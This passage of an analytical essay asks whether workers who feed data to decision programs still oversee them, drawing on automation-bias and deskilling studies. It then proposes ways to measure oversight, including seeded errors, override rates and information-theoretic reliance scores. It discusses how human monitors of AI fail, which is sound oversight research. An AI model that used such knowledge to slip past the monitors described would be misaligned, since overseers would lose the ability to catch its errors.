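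The experts would also have to repeat the exercise as training continues. If their marks rise with the rubric scores, the rubric's writer has good reason to trust her criteria. If the scores keep rising but the experts' marks don't, the model is learning to satisfy the rubric without giving better answers. A fair comparison would have another group of experts spend the same number of hours reading outputs directly, and then count the serious errors each group prevented.

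## Does the change of role weaken oversight? The argument tested

Experts can re-mark a sample of a model's answers because they know what a good answer looks like. After years of filling in forms, the caseworker may no longer know what a fraudulent claim looks like. If so, an hour with the files won't make her an overseer again, and the office has lost more than her time. The argument that this happens has five premises:

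1. To check an output, a person needs an independent standard.
2. She keeps up that standard by practising the task itself.
3. Input work gives her practice in the system's categories instead.
4. So if she translates for long enough, she loses the ability to check.
5. The organisation still counts her as a safeguard, so errors go uncaught and nobody builds other safeguards.

### Premise 1: checking needs an independent standard

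*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper about doctors who use language models, argues that a second reader makes patients safer only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. For example, suppose a program misses 10% of heart murmurs and a doctor working alone misses 20%.

Share that both miss = share the program misses × share of those that the doctor also misses

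If her misses are independent of the program's, the two together miss 10% × 20% = 2%. If she takes her answer from the program, she also misses everything it misses, so together they miss 10% × 100% = 10%, and patients are no safer than with the program alone.

So an independent standard is necessary, but a recent experiment suggests that having one isn't enough. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI system advising them had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had set its answers themselves. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they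 also paired each sound with a picture made from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others had to listen and commit to their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then change their minds. Psychologists call this second procedure *cognitive forcing*, and many people recommend it to keep reviewers thinking.

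With the AI's advice, participants were right about 81% of the first ten recordings, which was worse than the AI alone. As the AI got worse, they corrected some of its errors and did better than it did, but their accuracy still fell to 58% by the last ten. In the group that answered before seeing the advice, unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, and from the second set onwards it was higher than participants' accuracy with the AI's help. This group had an independent standard in the answers they had just written down, but they often abandoned it.

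Cognitive forcing didn't help overall. In the last ten recordings, the participants who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Guessing would have scored 50%. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so the gap may not mean that answering first does harm.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly whether it had changed. Participants who answered first lost confidence in their own answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led these participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

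This was a laboratory task with no patient to examine, and few real systems drop from 90% to zero in an afternoon. A doctor might notice a real fault more easily if they could also take the patient's blood pressure, or less easily if the fault came and went.

Flight simulator experiments produced similar results much earlier. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared 80 student volunteers on a simulated flight task, some with only the instruments and others who also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The volunteers who had only the instruments monitored better. According to Aviation Today (2000), the response rate of those with the computer was not "even close".

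Professional pilots make these errors too. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, puts their error rate in such studies at around 55% when the information they needed was available to check. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots tended to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. That may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

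The students in the simulator and the doctors with headphones hadn't spent years away from the task, and they let errors through with their skills intact. An organisation can therefore lose its check on a machine long before anyone becomes deskilled. This supports the argument's conclusion but makes its middle steps less important. It also means the overseer was never a perfect safeguard. In the benefits office, 1.8 outputs a day were wrong. If a caseworker with time to check caught 58% of them, as the participants did with the last ten recordings, turning her into a translator would eliminate about one correction a day, not the nearly two that a perfect overseer would make.

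### Premise 2: practice keeps the standard up

The best-known evidence for this premise comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for marking possible growths on the screen. The system was then on for some days and off for others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done on days it was off in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

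| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Doctor found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points is probably not due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. It remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

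Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. After Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from the waiting list. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months; they may just have changed their habits.

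The last column of the table gives some support to his first point. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, and the AI made up for it, that share should have been at least 28.4%. A heavier workload or different patients could have lowered the later rates both with and without the AI. But after adjustment, the difference between the first and last columns could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues also interpret the same figures differently, suspecting that trials of this technology exaggerate its benefits because doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it.

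In a letter responding to the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, which they call "skill reallocation": doctors who can rely on a tool for one part of a task practise that part less and pay more attention to others. They argue that this is harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the tool fails or misleads. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating.

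A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% and then fell to 36.3%, which was not significantly different from the starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

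The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may wear off. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their unaided work. But the study's team included some of the system's developers, and doctors may improve over three years whatever tools they use.

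Even the reassuring results don't settle much for the caseworker, though, because all these doctors kept steering the camera and looking at the bowel wall, with or without the AI, while she has stopped judging claims altogether. Her position is closer to that of airline pilots who leave most of a flight to the computers. The psychologist Casner and his colleagues tested 16 such pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and found that their hand-eye skills lasted better than their ability to reason about the flight. Casner told Inside Science that reasoning and troubleshooting are "use it or lose it" skills.

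Cancer specialists have described something similar. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with 42 staff at a hospital system where software had begun drafting radiation treatment plans. Planning became 15% faster. After some months, one specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly. The evidence comes from interviews, workshops and sessions in which clinicians thought aloud, so it shows what they noticed about themselves more reliably than how much skill they lost.

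Practice probably matters for judgement, but these studies don't show how quickly people lose the ability to judge cases once they stop doing it. The most quoted figure, the six-point drop in Poland, may be partly due to a busy winter.

### Premises 3 and 4: what a translator practises instead

None of these experiments isolates the effect of input work. The doctors and pilots had help with their judgements, but none of them were switched from judging to filling in forms. The claim that input work trains people in the system's categories instead of the task is therefore an inference.

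The argument that the change of role weakens oversight is reasonable. A caseworker who has entered ten thousand claims knows immediately whether a weekend taxi fare counts as "irregular income" or "self-employment". She makes that distinction many times a day, and the form flags anything she leaves out. Filling it in never requires her to judge whether a claim looks honest. She may also never learn which claims turned out to be fraudulent, and it is hard to improve a judgement without finding out whether it was right. Patriot crews trained mainly in procedures were in much the same position.

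But input work may also teach people something about the task, as it perhaps did for the flight crews in NASA's simulator. Someone who reads sixty files a day may keep a good sense of an ordinary family's rent and wages, which is part of what she would need to spot a strange ranking.

An experiment could separate these effects. An office could have two groups of new caseworkers process the same claims for six months. One group would only fill in the form. The other would also write down, before seeing the ranking, which claims they would investigate, and later learn what the investigators found. Both groups would then have the same amount of time to find mistakes in the same ranked list. If the first group caught nearly as many as the second, input work would be better training than assumed here.

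Until someone does this, premise 4 is a conjecture about how quickly translators lose the ability to check. It is most convincing for someone who once judged cases, now only types them in, and never hears how they turned out. It hardly applies to an accountant who fills in tax software but also argues with the tax office. Someone who joined the office after it adopted the program can't do the checking, but she never had the ability, so she didn't lose it.

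### Premise 5: the organisation still relies on her

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI system's outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* points out that such guidance rarely specifies where to place the reviewer or how to tell whether the review works. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warn against depending on doctors' watchfulness to make AI safe.

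It is harder to show that organisations fail to build other safeguards because they believe they already have one. Nobody can observe what a hospital would have built if it had trusted its doctors less. But a director who thinks a caseworker reads every ranking has little reason to pay someone else to test the program.

But some organisations respond when they find that their reviewers miss things. Anthropic measured how rarely its testers refused a dangerous command and then replaced most permission requests with an automated check. The British benefits department hides the risk rating from the employee who reviews a request, so the reviewer can't simply agree with it. This premise therefore describes organisations that have never measured how much their reviewers catch. Most organisations may have this failing, but they could correct it without changing anyone's job.

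### Translators know where the data are bad

The caseworker might object that she is a better check than any more senior reviewer. She knows which employer sends payslips a month late and which block of flats appears in the address list under two names. Many of a program's errors begin with data problems like these, and a reviewer who sees only the finished ranking would not know about them.

The heart-sound experiment shows how useful this knowledge could be. When the pictures no longer matched the sounds, most participants didn't report that the system had become less reliable. A technician who had prepared the files might have seen the mismatch at once. The objection defeats the strongest reading of premise 4, because a long-serving translator may lose the ability to judge claims while becoming very good at spotting bad data.

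The caseworker's knowledge helps only if she can connect it to an output. The Dutch intelligence officers discovered their model's probable error about burglary times after they began comparing its predictions with police reports. A caseworker who never sees the list can correct an address, but she can't tell that the two names for one block of flats have pushed forty families to the top. Her knowledge of the data also won't reveal a fault in the program itself, such as the misread rents. Her expertise is a good reason to show her the outputs and give her someone to report to, but it doesn't replace either.

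### When the machine is usually right

The office may be better off without her overrides. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better.

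In a trial described by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors solving written cases scored 76% with the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Critics of human review conclude that where AI is consistently better, a reviewer adds "noise rather than signal", in the words of *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

The condition for a useful reviewer is easy to write down. Let *a* be the share of outputs that are right, *c* the share of wrong outputs she corrects, and *s* the share of right outputs she spoils. Then:

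Final accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

The operator improves the result only if (1 − a)c is greater than as, where a is the share of the program's outputs that are right, c is the share of errors she corrects, and s is the share of right outputs she spoils. Suppose she corrects 60% of the errors. If the program is right 90% of the time, she makes the result worse when she spoils more than about one right output in 15. If it is right 99% of the time, the limit is about one in 165. As the program improves, she has to be far more selective about what she changes to avoid doing harm.

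The best reply is that the caseworker may have information the program lacks, such as a death in the claimant's family. The doctors in the GPT-4 trial worked from the same written cases as the model. If the caseworker overrides the program only when she has such information, she can correct many errors and spoil very few right answers. The program's accuracy can also change. Participants in the heart-sound experiment relied on a 96% accuracy figure that was no longer true, and a reviewer who trusts last year's test results could make the same mistake.

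People and AI can also work well together when someone designs the arrangement carefully. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez also describes, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. They also had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common, so the radiologists had not saved time by reading carelessly.

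Where a program is more accurate than its reviewer and she knows nothing it doesn't, the objection succeeds, and the office should stop asking her to override it. But the program is accurate only at meeting its own objective, so someone must still be able to object when it delays rent money for a family facing eviction. The program's accuracy also doesn't justify employing someone only to translate its decisions and calling her the safeguard.

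### Leaving the checking to auditors

If individual reviewers are unreliable, perhaps organisations should check their systems in bulk instead. The law professor Nicholson Price proposes that developers test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, and that experts audit random samples of its work once it is in use, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). This would help clinics that can't spare a specialist to check every result.

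In the heart-sound experiment, participants listened to forty recordings, and most never noticed that the AI had become less accurate. A small audit would very likely have caught the decline. Suppose a hospital tested the AI on ten recordings with known diagnoses and raised the alarm if the AI got two or more wrong. An AI that was 96% accurate would trigger a false alarm about 6% of the time. One that had dropped to 60% would trigger the alarm about 95% of the time.

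Outside researchers found a similar problem in a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it only 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Staff had not detected the weakness in routine use, according to Sánchez, and no doctor treating patients sees enough cases to calculate such a figure.

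Audits are therefore better than individual reviewers at finding faults that affect many cases. But they have problems of their own:

- An audit needs correct answers to compare with the outputs, and someone has to supply them. If practice keeps judgement sharp, the auditors need practice too. A hospital where nobody has diagnosed a heart murmur unaided for ten years will struggle to put together its ten recordings.
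- Auditors work from the records that translators create, which may hide choices like those Ontario's caseworkers made.
- An audit in June can't restore a payment that a family needed in March.
- Audits cost money. Price told Michigan Law that the places able to put the most effort into getting such systems right are rich institutions such as Michigan and Harvard.

An office has reason to use both auditors and caseworkers. An auditor can find how often the program is wrong, for example about 5% of families, but the caseworker may be the only person who can tell that it is wrong about a particular family. An office that moves its oversight to auditors should stop describing the caseworker as the check on the program, because otherwise she will be blamed for errors that only the auditors could have found.

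### Do institutions still need the translator?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a larger question than whether a person can catch a machine's errors. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to take part. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI did most of the work and the government taxed AI companies instead, it would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Voting and the law would remain, but people would have less power to defend them.

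This is a theory about the future, and there is some evidence against a simple version of it. Many countries pay pensions to people who will never work again. Pensioners can vote, though, and they have children who work, so they still have some of the leverage the theory is about.

Translators seem at first to have kept this leverage, because the ranking program can't run until someone has typed in the claims. If every caseworker went on strike, the office would be in trouble within a week. Translators may even have more bargaining power than overseers, because nobody would notice for months if overseers stopped checking.

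But a strike gives input translators power over whether the system runs, and to use that power to change its decisions, they would need to know what it decides. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd because he can see it, but a clerk who enters addresses may never learn that someone is using them to plan arrests, so she has no reason to refuse. Input translators could probably win better pay by striking. To win fairer treatment for claimants, they would have to find out how the program treats claimants, as Ontario's caseworkers did.

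The claimant has much less leverage because the office doesn't need his work. His only leverage is a caseworker who has met him. If she can only pass his details to the program and its answer back to him, the office still needs her, but it doesn't have to consider what she knows about him.

A translator's leverage also lasts only until someone finds another way to collect the inputs. The Dutch student grants office depended on its typists for years, until students began sending in their details electronically. Translators may even help create the alternative, for instance when their approvals become training data for a later system.

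## How the change of role could be detected

An office can measure whether a caseworker still checks the program's ranking or only supplies it with data. The simplest method is to ask her, but people judge their own checking badly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

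Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful. Sixteen participants caught one defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings weren't more thorough than people who gave themselves low ones. A caseworker's answers might therefore reveal a change in her habits over a year, but would be a poor way to compare her with a colleague.

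### Where the minutes go

An observer or the software's logs can record how many minutes the caseworker spends on input work and how many she spends reading the list, comparing it with the files and changing it. Repeating the measurement a year later would show whether a longer form had reduced the time she spends checking, even if nobody had planned that. NASA researchers similarly timed how long pilots spent head-down at the keypad.

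Preparing input for the program and checking its output can look the same, because an operator reads a payslip to fill in the form and may read it again to judge how the program ranked the claim. A workable rule is to count her work as possible checking only if she does it after the ranking, and to count everything earlier as input work.

A very short review time is better evidence of whether an operator checked a ranking than a long one is. If she accepts the ranking after five seconds, she can't have opened the file. Bollinger and colleagues use the twenty-second approvals of targets in Gaza as an example of people who were present without being in control. Ten minutes is harder to interpret, because it might include a phone call or a check that could never have exposed the error.

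Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect. But in 23 of those, the extra check was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. A participant could have exposed this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should come to zero, but not by rerunning the supplied example. Similarly, a caseworker could spend a minute confirming that the name on the file matches the name on the list and still miss a monthly rent that the program had read as weekly.

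Good reviewers can also look idle in logs. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and weren't typing for 62% of that time. On tasks where they didn't fix it, they averaged 5.8 minutes and weren't typing for 43% of the time. Typing speed and cursor distance made no difference, and eye-tracking and heart-rate measurements didn't reliably separate the two groups of tasks either. Some of the extra time probably went on repairing the defect, so the gap doesn't show exactly how long it took to find. But an employer who measured work by keystrokes would misjudge who was overseeing the agent.

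### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Override rates are easy to calculate, because the software usually stores both the output and the final decision. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is a reason to look more closely, but a rate above zero is much harder to interpret.

Suppose a program is right in 95% of cases and two people each review 1,000 of its outputs. The careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the good outputs, while the careless one catches 10% and wrongly rejects about 5.7%.

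| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs she corrects, out of 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Right outputs she rejects, out of 950 | 19 | 54 |
| Total overrides | 59 | 59 |
| Override rate | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 29 | 99 |

Without a reviewer, 50 decisions would be wrong. Of two reviewers with exactly the same override rate, one reduces that number by about two fifths and the other nearly doubles it.

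The override rate can also fall without any change in the reviewer. If the program improves to 99% accuracy, the careful reviewer overrides only 2.8% of cases. A director who saw the rate halve might wrongly conclude that she had stopped paying attention.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends recording correction rates, the reasons for each rejection and the time spent on reviews. It warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight, so someone should also review individual cases. It also warns that the number of appeals isn't necessarily a good measure of how many errors got through, because people may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences.

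Checking individual overrides would quickly distinguish the two reviewers in the table, since 40 of the first one's were right and only five of the second one's. The errors they let through are harder to find. A sample of 100 outputs that the careful reviewer accepted would contain about one error, and a sample of the same size from her colleague about five, so chance could easily hide the difference. Because real errors are too rare for a quick test, some organisations insert errors deliberately.

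### Airports that plant bombs in the picture

A *seeded error* is a known mistake placed among real outputs to test whether the reviewer catches it. Schwaninger and Wales, who studied airport security training, note that the psychologist Broadbent discussed the principle in 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports have since used it on a very large scale.

In *threat image projection*, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. If the screener suspects something, she presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. Her *hit rate* is the share of projected threats she finds. People tend to overlook things they rarely see, and real bombs are extremely rare, so the projections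 also give screeners something to find.

The test is useful only if the scores reflect real differences in skill. In 2025, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance. They split each screener's results into two halves and compared the halves, then used a standard formula to predict the effect of a longer test:

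r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is that of a test k times as long. For example, if 50 projections give a reliability of 0.54, 100 give about 0.70, which is roughly what the airport's data showed. The usual minimum for comparing groups is 0.7. Decisions that affect one person's job need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 projections per screener and reaching 0.9 took 481, while a typical screener saw 345 in six months.

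The scores also predicted how well screeners found real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people working for the airport tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags, and screeners caught 79% of the attempts. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a larger share of the projections than of the real objects, so a screener's projection score probably overstates how many real objects they find.

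Over the four years, average hit rates rose until many screeners were close to the maximum, and the test became worse at telling them apart. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 projections at the start and 189 at the end. Buser and colleagues could not determine whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the pictures.

A hit rate has another weakness, because someone who raised the alarm for every bag would score 100%. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that some screeners never raised an alarm on a bag without a projection, while one did so for 19% of them. A few of these alarms may have been for real prohibited items. They recommend combining hits and false alarms in a single measure of sensitivity, which requires harmless test cases as well as dangerous ones. The usual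 measure is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who guesses scores 0. Of the two reviewers with the same override rate, the careful one scores about 2.9 and the careless one about 0.3. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, the kind of task psychologists developed this measure for.

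#### Twelve out of forty

The benefits office could invent claimants whose files plainly show that they are honest, and put them near the top of the list. Suppose the caseworker gets one such claim a day among her sixty, which is within the range that airports use. After forty working days, she has caught 12 of the 40, or 30%. A standard formula gives the range of true catch rates that fit this result:

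(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.3, n = 40 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 45%. The director can conclude that she probably misses most errors of this kind, but not that she is worse than a colleague who caught 18 of the 40, because the colleague's interval, about 31% to 60%, overlaps hers.

Her score applies only to errors that resemble the planted ones. If all the invented claimants have obviously honest files, she may do much worse with a subtle fault in the rents. If her job doesn't include seeing the list, she will catch none of the forty, but the office could have learned that without a test.

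#### The effect of being tested

Projecting an image of a gun onto a bag's X-ray harms nobody and delays the passenger by only a few seconds. But if the office deliberately misranked a real family's claim and the caseworker missed it, the family might not be able to pay its rent. The planted claims therefore have to belong to invented people, or the software has to remove them before they affect a payment.

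The tests also affect the staff. Airport screeners know that the projections exist, though not which bags will contain them. A caseworker who discovered a secret test would have good reason to distrust her manager, and might spend her time looking for traps instead of errors. The office should therefore tell caseworkers in advance that some claims will be planted and what it will do with the scores. The EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their results. Penalties based on only forty planted claims per person would depend largely on luck.

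Testing people also changes how they work. Participants in the coding experiment saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One said the results had made him think "there might be a trap". Planted errors may therefore show how a caseworker performs when she is more alert than usual.

That alertness may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only a hint. Still, if an office tells the caseworker straight away that she has missed a planted claim, it should probably not judge her by whether she catches the next one.

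Anthropic ran the same kind of test as the airports when it planted a dangerous command, and a company that relies on human approval could repeat that test every few months.

### Decisions made before the output appears

Planted errors show whether the caseworker catches mistakes, but not whether her opinion affects ordinary decisions. To find that out, the office has to know what she would have decided without the program. The definition of reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise assumes that researchers have the prediction a person made before seeing the AI's recommendation.

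For a random sample of claims, the software could hide the ranking until she has written down "pay" or "hold". She then sees the output and makes the final decision. In the letters of the earlier diagram, the office now has her judgement *J*, the machine's output *M* and the decision *D* for each claim. It can calculate the *conditional mutual information* between her judgement and the decision, given the output:

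I(J; D | M) = H(D | M) − H(D | M, J)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(D | M) is the uncertainty left about the decision when the output is known, and H(D | M, J) is the uncertainty left when the operator's earlier judgement is also known. The difference is how much information her judgement adds about the decision beyond what the output gives. If it is near zero, her earlier judgement has no visible effect on the decision after the output appears.

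Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a related score that doesn't need a blind judgement. In the same notation, it is H(D | M) / H(D), the share of the uncertainty about the decision that the machine does not remove. They attribute all of that share to the person.

The table compares the two measures for 100 invented claims. The program's output is "pay" for half and "hold" for the other half, and the caseworker's blind judgement differs from that output on ten claims of each kind.

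| What she does after seeing the output | Overrides | Douer and Meyer's score | I(J; D \| M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the program | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides one claim in ten at random | 10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Keeps to her own view in half of the disagreements | 10 | 0.47 | 0.27 bits |
| Always keeps to her own view | 20 | 0.72 | 0.72 bits |

In the third row, she overrides 10% of claims, so H(D | M) is 0.47 bits. Once we know her blind judgement, the only uncertain decisions are those in the 20% of claims where she disagreed. Each of these is equally likely to go either way, so H(D | M, J) is 0.20 bits. The difference is 0.27 bits.

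The second row shows why the blind judgement is worth collecting. Douer and Meyer's measure gives random overrides the same score as considered ones, because they assume no noise inside the system. They also assume that the person and the machine behave the same way throughout. Role drift breaks this second assumption, so an office using either measure should calculate it separately for each quarter.

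#### Why she has to disagree sometimes

If her blind judgement matches the program every time, the conditional mutual information is zero, whatever she would do in a disagreement. She could be an excellent reviewer of an excellent program, or someone who would have given way to it at once. If she disagrees in 5% of claims, the figure can't exceed 0.29 bits, and a sample of 100 contains only about five informative claims. The office may need several hundred blind judgements. It should also report how many disagreements there were and how often her view won, which managers will find easier to understand than bits.

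Small samples also tend to give a figure slightly above zero by chance. The office can check for this by repeatedly shuffling her judgements among claims with the same output and recalculating the figure each time. If the shuffled figures are often as high as the real one, her judgement may have had no effect.

#### Influence, knowledge and value

A caseworker who always insists on her own opinion gets the highest score in the table, even if her opinion is usually wrong. To find out whether she knows anything useful, the office has to compare her blind judgements with the truth.

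*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks, and applies it to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. The researchers paired patients who had nearly identical inputs to a standard risk score, then randomly swapped the doctors' decisions within pairs. If the doctors had known nothing beyond those inputs, the swaps would have made little difference to how well decisions matched what patients turned out to need. The real decisions matched better, which indicates that the doctors were using information the score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than they were overall.

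If the caseworker passes a test like this and her conditional mutual information is near zero, she has useful knowledge that isn't affecting the decisions. That would be strong evidence that she is able to oversee the optimizer but has stopped doing so.

But some knowledge shouldn't change a decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, propose measuring *boundary regret*, the expected loss from keeping the machine's choice after learning what the person knows. Suppose the office gives four points for paying an honest claim, one for holding a fraudulent one and none for a mistake. It should hold a claim only if the probability of fraud is above 80%. The program estimates 60% and pays. If the caseworker finds a payslip that raises the probability to 75%, paying is still worth more (1.00 against 0.75), so the boundary regret is zero. If the payslip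 raises it to 90%, holding is worth 0.9 and paying 0.4, so the boundary regret is 0.5.

Shah and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays with five radiologists and an AI model. The radiologists' readings added a lot of information beyond the model's predictions. But when the researchers set the values so that only a probability above five sixths justified treatment, about 97% of the cases with the strongest disagreement had no boundary regret. An office that counted every useful fact as successful oversight would overestimate how much its reviewers contributed.

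#### Judges in Wisconsin

Courts in Dane County, Wisconsin, have tried a simpler version of this comparison with real decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in which a judge setting bail saw an algorithm's recommendation in randomly chosen cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 24% when the judge had.

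The recommendation evidently changed some decisions, but the judge still went against it in almost a quarter of the cases. A fall in disagreement to 1% would have been strong evidence that the judge was approving recommendations automatically. The judge's error rate was about the same with and without the recommendation, and the algorithm alone tended to do worse.

Nobody had to decide the same case twice, which makes this design practical for a busy office. Writing down a blind judgement may also make a person think harder or cling to it, and this design avoids that problem. But each case was in only one group, so the trial can't show which decisions changed, and it doesn't provide the pairs of judgements and decisions needed to calculate the conditional mutual information.

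### Traces in the inputs

The Ontario caseworkers Raso studied chose their entries to steer the output, so their final decisions always matched it. They could therefore score zero on conditional mutual information, and signs of their judgement would have to come from what they typed.

If the software keeps every version of a form, an analyst can look for claims that someone re-entered until the result changed. Many re-entries will have innocent causes, such as a late payslip or a corrected typing error. Suppose that staff re-entered 200 claims and 170 of the changes turned a refusal into a payment. Staff may have been steering the result, but claimants also complain more about refusals than about payments, so staff hear more about mistakes that lead to refusals. The analyst could compare these figures with a period when the software hid the result until the caseworker submitted the form.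 Far fewer changes from refusal to payment in that period would suggest that caseworkers were responding to the displayed result.

#### The scores just below 47

Colombia's first national poverty index left much larger traces. Municipal officials interviewed households about their homes, education, family and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. City families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records from 1994 to 2003 covering about 18 million people.

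The central government gave local officials the scoring formula some time after July 1997. From 1998, far fewer people had scores just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over the following years. A pile-up of cases on the favourable side of a threshold is called *bunching*. To measure it, Camacho and Conover took the share of interviews in the three points below the threshold, subtracted the share in the three points above it, and divided by three. If 6% of an office's claims fell in the three points below and 3% in the three points above, the result would be one percentage point per point on the scale.

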